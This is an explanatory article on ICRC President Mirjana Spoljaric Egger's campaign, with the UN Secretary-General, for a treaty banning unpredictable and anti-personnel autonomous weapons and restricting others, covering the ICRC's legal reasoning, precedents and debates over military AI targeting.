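# ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric Egger's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

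## Mirjana Spoljaric Egger and the Red Cross position before October 2023

Mirjana Spoljaric Egger is a Swiss diplomat who has been president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) since October 2022. The ICRC is a neutral body, based in Geneva, that promotes the law of armed conflict and helps people affected by war. In October 2023 she and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. They renewed the call in August 2026, as Larson (2026) reported for the news agency AFP in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. States ended their talks that November without deciding to negotiate a treaty.

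Most of what Spoljaric asked for was ICRC policy before she took office.

### Career and presidency

Spoljaric studied philosophy, economics and international law at the universities of Basel and Geneva. According to the ICRC's official biography, *Mirjana Spoljaric Egger*, she worked early in her career at the Swiss embassy in Cairo and the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, and later led the political team at Switzerland's mission to the UN in New York. From 2010 to 2012 she was a senior adviser at the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, on secondment from the Swiss foreign service. In 2015 she became head of the UN division at Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA 2021). In August 2018 she moved to the UN Development Programme, where she ran the bureau for Europe and the former Soviet states as an assistant secretary-general.

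The ICRC's Assembly, its supreme governing body, chose Spoljaric Egger in November 2021 to succeed Peter Maurer. She is the first woman to lead the organisation and, like most of her predecessors, a former Swiss diplomat, as is customary for the post according to Swissinfo. The Assembly re-elected her on 4 February 2026 for a second four-year term (ICRC, 2026). The president chairs the Assembly and is primarily responsible for relations with governments, so public appeals to states fall to her. She oversees about 17,000 staff in 90 countries and an annual budget of roughly 1.8 billion Swiss francs. In September 2024 she and six states launched a Global Initiative to revive political commitment to the laws of war, and 120 states have since joined the initiative.

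### Why states listen to the ICRC

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The ICRC has been closely involved in developing this law from the start. It was founded in 1863 and prompted states to adopt the original Geneva Convention a year later, according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 now bind every state. The ICRC is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, but states gave it its mandate through those conventions and their later protocols, and it has an international legal personality that ordinary charities lack.

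The ICRC also has direct experience of war. In conflicts between states, its delegates have a right to visit prisoners of war, and they normally raise any violations they find in confidence with the authorities responsible (ICRC, 2017). Because it works this way, the ICRC makes few public demands for new law. Experts told the journalist Patrick Tucker that its 2021 call for new law on autonomous weapons would reshape the international discussion. In *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Tucker (2021) attributed this to the group's "unique standing among governments".

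That standing does not include a vote. Under the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, the ICRC may "prepare any development" of IHL. In practice, it consults governments and writes draft texts, including the first drafts of the Geneva Conventions, which diplomatic conferences then amend and adopt. It has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 1990, when 138 member states sponsored the resolution inviting it to take part (ICRC, 1990). An observer can speak and circulate papers, but only states can decide whether to start negotiating a treaty and whether to adopt it.

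### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if no person chooses its specific target, as someone does with most weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the system, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or sound. The weapon strikes when those readings match its target profile, a generalized pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

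Armed forces already use weapons that fit this description. The crudest are mines, which go off when someone or something triggers them. Warships carry close-in defence guns that can detect and fire on incoming missiles. Active protection systems on tanks and other vehicles strike incoming rockets and other munitions. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, wait over an area before they strike. Human operators choose the targets for most of them, but some have autonomous modes for use against radars and possibly vehicles.

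Many of these weapons contain no artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software. A mine needs no software. A drone that uses AI to navigate, however, is not an autonomous weapon if a person still chooses what it attacks. Decision-support systems, which advise people on military decisions, for example by proposing targets, are not autonomous weapons either if a person decides on the strike. A treaty using the ICRC's definition would therefore cover some very old technology but exclude much of the newest.

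In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from anti-personnel mines. In August 2026 Larson reported that experts said there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

Autonomous weapons matter to the ICRC because IHL requires people to make judgements about particular attacks. Under the principle of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Those planning or deciding on an attack must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander who does not know what a weapon will strike has to make all these judgements in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out.

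### The position of May 2021

The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For six years it left open whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021, it published a position paper calling for new legally binding rules, arguing that existing law does "not hold all the answers" (ICRC, 2021). The new rules would clarify what the law already requires and add to it where it falls short, including on ethical questions.

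Maurer presented the position to diplomats in an online briefing. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, he asked them to imagine a weapon meant to hit vehicles carrying soldiers. Civilian buses of a similar shape trigger its sensor, and it begins to strike buses over a wide area while the user cannot switch it off.

The ICRC asked for two bans. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used" in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. Because the wording includes use, the ban could cover a weapon that behaves predictably at sea if someone sent it into a city. The ICRC accepted that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to a degree, since the user never picks the exact target. The ban's reach therefore depends on how much understanding counts as "sufficient", and the 2021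 text did not set that threshold. The ICRC was most worried about machine learning, which can make a weapon's workings opaque even to its operators and can alter its behaviour during use.

The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target people directly. Under this ban, strikes on objects could still kill people. Maurer named tanks, which usually have crews, among the objects that autonomous weapons might still attack.

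For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposed restrictions, which it modelled on what armed forces were mostly doing already.

| Subject of the limit | What the ICRC recommended | Practice it observed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Military objectives by nature: objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, missiles and warships | Mostly projectiles, aircraft, naval vessels, radars and military vehicles |
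| Duration, area and scale | Limits that let a person exercise judgement and control over a specific attack | Mostly short periods in autonomous mode; many weapons fixed in place |
| Situation of use | Places where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Mostly such places, or areas that barriers, warning signs or exclusion zones keep clear |
| Human supervision | Effective oversight by a person who can intervene in time and deactivate the weapon | Real-time supervision of almost all systems |

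The ICRC presented the limits on targets and situations as examples of what states might agree, introducing both with "such as". It said that the exact scope of the rules needed more discussion.

The ICRC argued that a treaty was still needed because this restraint by armed forces was voluntary and could disappear quickly. Many remote-controlled weapons could already find, track or select targets by themselves, and letting them fire by themselves too would take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. Sentry guns at certain borders and military bases, for example, selected human targets autonomously. As far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise each use of force, but manufacturers had already offered versions that would fire without that authorisation.

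The ICRC listed the reasons armed forces have to take that step. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and can keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link. They can close off an area without soldiers to watch it, and a small crew can deploy them in large numbers. Some proponents add that they would be more accurate than human-controlled weapons, or would obey the law better than human soldiers do. The ICRC replied that this is the wrong comparison. People use both kinds of weapon, so the choice is between people striking targets they have chosen and people striking targets they have not specifically chosen. On that comparison, it argued, autonomy makes the existing difficulties worse. This argument is based on how the weapons work, not on measurements of their errors. It is most persuasive for targets that look like civilian ones, such as trucks, and least persuasive for incoming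 missiles, against which the ICRC accepted the use of autonomous weapons under restrictions.

### Why this is not a total ban

The 2021 proposal would let navies keep their missile-defence guns and armies keep the active protection systems on their tanks, provided that these weapons stayed within its limits. Maurer also told diplomats that the recommendations would not stop armed forces from using digital technology in other ways, such as to make weapons more precise or to help people make decisions.

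Campaigners did not always convey that the ICRC wanted to ban only some autonomous weapons. The day after the briefing, Human Rights Watch (2021) announced that the ICRC wanted governments to "ban fully autonomous weapons", though it also mentioned rules that would both prohibit and regulate. The disarmament group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, followed the ICRC's text more closely and treated its structure of two prohibitions and regulation of the rest as significant in itself. The ICRC still has to correct the belief that it wants a total ban. Larson reported that in August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms and conduct of hostilities unit, stressed to reporters that it was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

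Spoljaric inherited the policy of combining bans and restrictions, now usually called the two-tier approach. Maurer had put it to governments again in December 2021 in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021), a statement to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States had been discussing these weapons under that treaty since 2014.

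### Spoljaric's first calls for binding limits

Less than five months into her presidency, Spoljaric Egger addressed autonomous weapons in a statement to Latin American and Caribbean governments, who met in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February 2023. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked for new binding rules with the same two bans and "strict constraints" on other autonomous weapons. She was blunter than Maurer about the diplomacy, citing a "lack of progress after nine years of discussions" in the CCW. She credited the region's governments with helping to stop weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions, and praised their part in the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. She did not tell them to leave the CCW, but her examples showed that states could negotiate weapons treaties outside it.

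Spoljaric addressed her second statement, *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict*, mainly to Europeans, at a conference in Luxembourg on 26 April 2023. She concentrated on why binding law was necessary, without spelling out the two bans again, and said that the ICRC does not ask for such law "often, or lightly". She argued that states agreed IHL applies to autonomous weapons but differed over which limits follow from it, and that new law would settle this. She compared the weapons to anti-personnel landmines, which states banned in 1997 and which had shown the harm that follows when the user does not choose the victim or the moment. Unlike a soldier who lays a mine, she said, the user of a mobile autonomous weapon may not know where it is.

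Little of this was new in substance. The bans and restrictions, the landmine precedent and the warning about software updates all came from the 2021 paper. Spoljaric added political pressure. Maurer had offered his recommendations for states' "consideration" and said that the ICRC would also support softer measures, such as a political declaration or good-practice guidance. Neither of her speeches mentioned these softer measures. She asked governments to "negotiate and adopt" a legally binding instrument and said that political leadership was missing. She first gave them a deadline, 2026, six months after Luxembourg, in the joint appeal with Guterres.

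## The October 2023 appeal and the argument for human control

In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* (5 October 2023), Guterres and Spoljaric asked political leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and finish them by 2026. Their text is much shorter than the ICRC's 2021 position paper and vaguer in places. In later speeches, Spoljaric supplied some of the missing detail and most of the moral argument.

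### Dangers and demands

Guterres and Spoljaric warned that autonomous weapons might make wars easier to start, the danger they explained most fully. A government that expects to lose few soldiers and believes that few civilians will die has less reason to hold back. They offered no evidence for this effect, but it does not depend on the weapons being inaccurate. A weapon with a reputation for sparing civilians could make starting a war easier still. The two leaders also warned of global instability and the growing availability of robotics and AI, and noted that scientists and industry leaders were also raising the alarm.

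Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They wrote that international law should prohibit machines "with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". They also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For all other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, what they strike and how much force they use. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

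Guterres and Spoljaric affirmed that states and individuals remain accountable under existing law. They wanted new rules because, as she had said in Luxembourg, states differ over what the existing ones require. One government could conclude that a commander must always be able to call off an autonomous weapon, while another could decide that careful testing beforehand is enough, and both could believe they were complying. A treaty would "clarify and strengthen" the law before the weapons did serious harm.

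According to Human Rights Watch, Guterres first proposed the 2026 deadline in the *New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 briefing paper. Even counting to the end of 2026, it left states little more than three years to agree on a treaty. More than a decade of UN discussions had not produced one.

### Explicit and implied demands

Most of the appeal's demands match the 2021 position, but some are less specific.

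| Demand | ICRC position, May 2021 | Joint appeal, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Explicit; depends on both the weapon's design and its use | Explicit, but refers only to how the weapon functions |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Explicit | Implied by the "moral line" and the sentence after it |
| Limits on targets | Military objectives by nature, as an example | Limits on types of target, without an example |
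| Limits on situations of use | Places without civilians, as an example | Limits on where and when, without mention of civilians |
| Human supervision | Explicit | Explicit |
| Deadline for a treaty | None | 2026 |

The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC had spelled out in 2021, is the least explicit demand in the joint text. Its nearest equivalent is the sentence about machines that take lives "without human involvement". That phrase could cover almost nothing, since a person activates every autonomous weapon, or it could cover even a weapon that destroys a tank and kills the crew, which the ICRC was willing to allow. Human Rights Watch's summary of what the treaty should contain listed the ban on unpredictable weapons and the restrictions on the rest, but no separate ban on targeting people. A Swissinfo interviewer later described the appeal more broadly, as a call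 to prohibit all lethal autonomous weapons.

Spoljaric removed the ambiguity in April 2024, at an Austrian government conference in Vienna. In her speech (ICRC, 2024), she said that states must prohibit autonomous weapons that "target humans directly" and must "explicitly prohibit" unpredictable ones. She repeated both bans that June at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. There she also described a trend away from the restrictions she sought, towards a wider range of targets, longer periods of use and fewer chances for people to intervene. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was reporting that armed forces were loosening limits on where, and against what, they might use such weapons.

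### "Software which writes itself"

Guterres and Spoljaric's example of an unpredictable weapon was one controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". The description is partly right. Engineers choose example data and write a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples, but they do not write the rules the program uses to tell a tank from a bus.

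However, training often ends before anyone uses the program. Developers fix many models at that point, and the software then changes no more than an ordinary program does. A fixed model will normally give the same answer to the same sensor reading. The phrase "writes itself" suits a weapon that keeps learning after activation. Its behaviour could change in the field, and earlier test results would then no longer apply. States could prevent this with a simple rule that the software must not change during use.

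Such a rule would not make the models less opaque. Engineers usually cannot tell from a model's internal numbers why it classified a vehicle as a tank, so they cannot be sure how it will classify a vehicle unlike any in its training data. They can test it, but the results are most reliable for conditions like those of the test. A weapon that uses a fixed model to recognise warships might have quite predictable effects on the open sea but unpredictable ones in a harbour full of ferries. A ban on unpredictable weapons therefore needs a threshold for unpredictability, which the 2021 paper left open and the ICRC's lawyers later worked on.

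ICRC representatives have explained the problem with machine learning in two ways. In the Swissinfo interview *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's example of an unpredictable weapon was one in which machines "learn" on their own. In Vienna, Spoljaric objected instead to "opaque machine learning algorithms", which better describes the problem with fixed models. Taken literally, the example in the joint appeal would rule out every autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning, however narrow its task or thorough its testing. That goes further than the ICRC's 2021 position, which did not rule out machine learning as such.

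### First reactions

Campaigners welcomed the appeal at once. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, pointed out that most states in the talks already supported new international rules, and blamed "a small number of states" for blocking progress. Human Rights Watch counted 100 states on record in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. It called the appeal's timeframe "bold" and useful to governments that wanted to move forward while the existing talks were failing.

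Both groups looked to the UN General Assembly, where Austria had put forward a resolution on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that the Assembly was open to states from every region and could take up ethics, the spread of weapons and international security, issues it thought the existing talks had neglected. The appeal did not name a forum for the negotiations.

Governments that doubted the need for a treaty already had an alternative. In February 2023 the United States had proposed a political declaration on military AI, which its officials described as "non-legally binding guidelines" (The Washington Times, 2023). They wanted to build agreement around good practice and let "strong international norms" develop from it. The newspaper added that China and Russia had shown no interest in restraining their arms programmes, which is one reason a government might hesitate to bind itself.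 Guterres and Spoljaric argued that clear red lines would benefit all states, but they did not explain how a treaty would work if major military powers stayed out.

Spoljaric said in Vienna that states had adopted seven new IHL treaties in three decades. She argued that these treaties save lives even though not every state has ratified them, because they influence government policy and the arms industry everywhere. She did not cite figures for this.

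### Agency, dignity and responsibility

Spoljaric made her moral case in parts, mainly in Vienna, in Singapore and at UN consultations in New York on 12 May 2025. Her main argument was about human agency. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody has considered that particular person, and nobody can decide to spare them. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) warned diplomats that letting the technology develop unchecked would mean a future where "machines can choose who lives and who dies". "Choose" is an imprecise word for what a sensor and a target profile do, and her argument is arguably stronger without it, because her objection is that no person makes that choice.

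The dignity argument concerns the person whom the weapon strikes. In Vienna she called handing life-and-death decisions to sensors and software "a dehumanizing process that undermines our shared humanity". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints* excerpts a statement from a year earlier, in which she asked whether people should tolerate a world where such decisions are "reduced to machine calculations". Her concern extends to soldiers, even though the laws of war let armies kill enemy combatants. In a speech on 75 years of the Geneva Conventions, she warned against dehumanising enemy fighters as well as civilians.

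She said less about responsibility, which the ICRC had stressed before her presidency. In the World Economic Forum's *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control* (2018), the ICRC argued that a soldier understands the law and the consequences of breaking it, and that this duty "cannot be transferred to a computer program". The joint appeal affirms that people remain accountable, so courts would still have someone to try. The worry is that the person who answers for a death may never have decided on it. In New York Spoljaric extended responsibility to governments, warning that a lack of political will now would leave future generations to live with the consequences. The title of a 15 October post on the ICRC's law blog, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), makes the same point bluntly.

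Artillery is an obvious problem for this argument, because gunners kill people they never see or consider as individuals. The ICRC can reply that a gunner still chooses a specific target, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not. On this view, the morally important act is choosing the target, not having contact with the victim.

The moral argument alone would support a wider ban than the one Spoljaric asked for. If it degrades a person to die because a sensor reading matched a profile, it degrades the crew of a tank too, yet the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks. The distinction between tanks and people makes more sense as a way of avoiding mistakes. A tank is military whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier may be wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not detect the difference. Spoljaric gave both kinds of reason in Vienna, saying that the ethical risks were "too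 stark" and the potential for harm to people whom the law protects was "too high".

### The precision objection

Critics can answer that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. If a more precise weapon would spare some of the civilians who die in such errors, banning it would mean more civilian deaths, and those people have dignity too. *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024), published on the ICRC's own law blog, summarises advocates' argument that AI can reduce civilian suffering "through more precise targeting and greater legal compliance".

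Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) for the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that "the biggest risk isn't from whether a human or a machine make decisions". He thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that merely copies current practice would speed up such errors, but armed forces could ask for tools that help prevent them. Lewis was discussing military AI in general and did not defend autonomous weapons. But if he is right, a treaty on who or what selects targets would address a smaller risk than the failure to check results.

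In *UN Security Council*, a statement to a debate there on AI, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, replied that promoters of new weapons have always called them more humane. In the First World War, she said, they presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they presented blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She added that civilians in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have seen "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes.

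Her examples are a good reason to distrust sales claims, but they do not show that autonomous weapons would be less accurate than soldiers. An army with advanced technology can devastate a city for reasons unrelated to its software, such as the number of strikes its commanders order or the civilian losses they accept. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, comes closer to a test. It examined early American use of AI in targeting in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This counts against the promise of precision, although the rise does not prove that AI caused it, and the software supported human targeting instead of selecting targets alone.

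People who argue that autonomous weapons would be more precise also lack direct evidence. There is no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons against people, so nobody can compare the weapons' record with that of soldiers. Better data could weaken the ICRC's practical case but not its argument from dignity, which applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Spoljaric did not say in any of the three speeches whether saving enough lives could outweigh that argument.

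### AI that only advises

Spoljaric's concern for human judgement extends to decision-support systems, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous weapons. In Singapore she said that AI was accelerating decisions about whom or what to target "in ways that surpass human cognitive capacity", and so was making those decisions worse. Droege warned that automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, could combine with speed and scale to reduce the commander's role to "simple rubber-stamping". In her speech on the Geneva Conventions, Spoljaric said that more civilians will die if developers train algorithms on lax targeting rules.

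The ICRC has asked for less than a treaty on these systems. In Singapore, Spoljaric asked that human judgement "remain central", especially in decisions that put lives and dignity at risk. In a submission to the UN on military AI, the ICRC took existing IHL as the starting point and invited states to identify where they might need further legal, policy or practical measures. Droege asked for structured discussions in the Security Council and the General Assembly. The ICRC blog post *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) proposes constraints on how armed forces design and use such software. Spoljaric has since used broader wording, and the title of her November 2026 Security Council speech (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*) refers to any "weapon, technology or method of war".

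The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows why advisory software matters. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) classed it as a decision-support program. It combines intelligence with satellite and drone images, recommends targets and helps users choose weapons. According to O'Connor, it helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within a month. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* put the first day's figure at ten times what had been possible before Maven.

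A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long each target was reviewed, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to check that targets were legitimate, and that mistakes would follow. Palantir's UK head has stressed that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision", MyJoyOnline reported.

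On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that its investigators blamed old intelligence, out-of-date satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, and that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had not compared old and new images had little reason to doubt that it was military.

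These accounts are compatible. Old data can mislead a reviewer with or without AI, and a faster process leaves less time to notice. Lewis's practical lesson from Minab was that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The case supports the ICRC's warning that a person's approval is not enough if that person cannot check what the software proposes, but it is not evidence about autonomous weapons. If a person approved the strike, as Palantir's account of Maven implies, the treaty that Spoljaric and Guterres asked for would not have covered it.

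## The legal case the Red Cross built in 2025 and 2026

Spoljaric left the details of the legal argument to the ICRC's lawyers, who published them in a position paper in October 2025. An updated edition with a summary and minor edits has been online since March 2026. The paper's bans and restrictions are essentially those the ICRC proposed in 2021, but this time the ICRC tried to derive them from law that states already accept. Most of the derivation starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

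### When an attack begins

States and armed groups can comply with IHL only through people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, places some duties directly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that a weapon can neither obey the law nor break it. Software can compare a vehicle's outline with a target profile, but a person must determine whether the vehicle is a lawful target and answer for the result. The ICRC's lawyers therefore reject the idea that an autonomous weapon makes the "decision" to attack.

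When that person has to judge depends on what counts as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". With a rifle, choosing the target, firing and hitting it all happen within seconds. But a soldier might activate an autonomous weapon at dawn, and it might strike at noon and again at two. Lawyers disagree about whether that is one attack or two, and whether it began at dawn or at noon.

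The ICRC interprets the law to mean that each time the weapon selects and strikes a specific target, it is a separate attack, and that all of these attacks begin when someone activates the weapon. No person selects targets after that point, so if an attack began only when the sensors found a match, the law would require a judgement that no person could make. The ICRC also points to a 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. If all the strikes counted as one attack, a commander could try to excuse a strike on a bus by pointing to the military gains from the others.

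The commander's judgement must therefore cover the whole area and period of operation, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander can do this only if few outcomes are possible, so the ICRC wants limits on targets, time and place. It acknowledges that views differ on what "attack" means. A government that says the attack begins only with the strike itself can more easily reject some of these limits.

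### Unpredictable weapons

IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a particular military target, and weapons whose effects nobody can keep within the limits the law sets. The ICRC considers the most opaque autonomous weapons to be among these. If a system prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is more concerned about machine-learning systems that change after activation, and its concern extends to complex swarms, whose joint behaviour a commander could predict only as probabilities.

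A weapon that passes this test can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. An autonomous weapon built to recognise troop carriers might work well in a desert, but using it where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. The proposed ban therefore covers use as well as design.

The 2021 paper did not settle how well users must understand a weapon. In the newer one, the ICRC asks that they be able to predict the weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". They must know what its sensors measure, what its target profile contains, how it might fail, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect it. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, whose users need to know that an enemy can fake GPS signals or block a laser with smoke, but do not need to read the bomb's code.

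Lawyers can still argue over this standard. It is also harder to derive the demand that people be able to *explain* the system than the demand that they be able to predict it, because the underlying rule concerns aim and effects. A fixed model might perform almost perfectly in tests even though nobody can explain its individual answers. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those "likely" to be unpredictable, but does not say whether good test results would be enough to clear one. The best defence of requiring an explanation is that it helps a reviewer judge whether the test results will hold in new conditions.

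### Why people are different from warships

The law allows armies to kill enemy soldiers, so the ban on targeting people needs a longer argument. A person's legal protection can depend on facts that no sensor measures. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps a civilian's protection from attack, but one who is helping the enemy loses it for as long as that participation lasts, even though the two might move in exactly the same way.

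Soldiers can also gain protection within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to defend themselves. States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France are among those that treat a white flag as one, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor may not reliably distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands from one preparing to fire. The person who activated the weapon an hour earlier could not have judged whether a soldier would be surrendering or badly wounded when the weapon struck.

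IHL also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could violate this rule if they cannot recognise surrender or injury, particularly in swarms, where one drone might wound a soldier and the next might strike the same soldier again. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which targeting people this way would not carry a significant risk of violations, though it does not claim that every such weapon is already illegal.

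The argument about objects also depends on how quickly their status can change. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite advantage at the time. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers meets this test only during that use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has carried troops but returned to purely civilian service before the strike. The bus still matches the target profile even though it is now a civilian object.

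Warships, tanks, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status is less likely to change between activation and strike. They are also easier to recognise. A weapon tuned to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, whereas one set to detect utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower for objectives that are military by nature. Destroying even a warship must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

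### Proportionality and precautions

Proportionality is hard to judge because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on a target, a place and a moment that the commander does not know. Several states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those on several radars in one air-defence system, but otherwise wants each strike assessed separately. Weighing harm against advantage is hardest in cities, where a strike can cut off services that civilians need. This is one reason the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

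The duty to take precautions continues after launch. If it becomes apparent that a target is not military, those responsible must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, so they need to be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself, but it does not accept that this feature alone satisfies the duty. A commander also could not plead that the weapon was too fast to stop. If another weapon would allow a warning or a last check, the law may require the commander to use that one.

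### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander sends an autonomous weapon to spend six hours watching a road for military trucks. In that time, 40 civilian trucks pass. Each has an independent 2% chance of matching the target profile, and the weapon strikes every match.

The expected number of wrongful strikes is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. The chance that no civilian truck matches is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so a system that correctly classifies 98% of civilian trucks still has about a 55% chance of striking at least one. The commander can reduce this danger without changing the software.

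| Conditions of use | Civilian trucks passing | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours on the main road | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 30 minutes on the same road | 3.3 on average | 0.07 | 6.5% |
| Six hours on a road with a tenth of the traffic | 4 | 0.08 | 7.8% |
| Six hours on a road closed to civilians | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The assumption of independence matters. If all 40 trucks were the same model, and there were a 2% chance that the profile wrongly fit that model, the expected number of wrongful strikes would still be 0.8, but the chance of any wrongful strike would fall to 2%. If the error occurred, the weapon could attack all 40 trucks. A 30-minute window would limit the damage to three or four trucks, but it would not make the error less likely.

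The calculation also leaves out how many people are in each truck, the military value of the mission and any supervisor who might intervene. It counts only mistaken matches, so it misses a bus that correctly matches the profile but is no longer in military use. In a real war nobody would know the error rate precisely, and the enemy might be trying to raise it.

Even an exact figure would not determine whether the mission is lawful, because IHL sets no acceptable percentage. The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply, which read literally would rule out a 6.5% risk. It also uses the phrase "reasonable degree of certainty", which might allow that risk. The ICRC does not specify in its position paper how much risk of error is acceptable.

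### Mines and lasers as precedents

The ICRC's closest precedent is the law on mines. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, when they added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most states decided that these restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, but did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC wants states to make the same distinction between people and objects for autonomous weapons.

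The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions offers a precedent for the restrictions because, in effect, states agreed in it to conditions under which a weapon may find its own target. The treaty exempts certain munitions that release fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single "target object" and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically.

The ban on blinding lasers is the ICRC's main example of acting early. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used the lasers on the battlefield, but remained free to develop lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC counts it among the most successful weapons bans because nobody had to give up a weapon already in service. It used the example again in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), a paper urging states to start negotiations.

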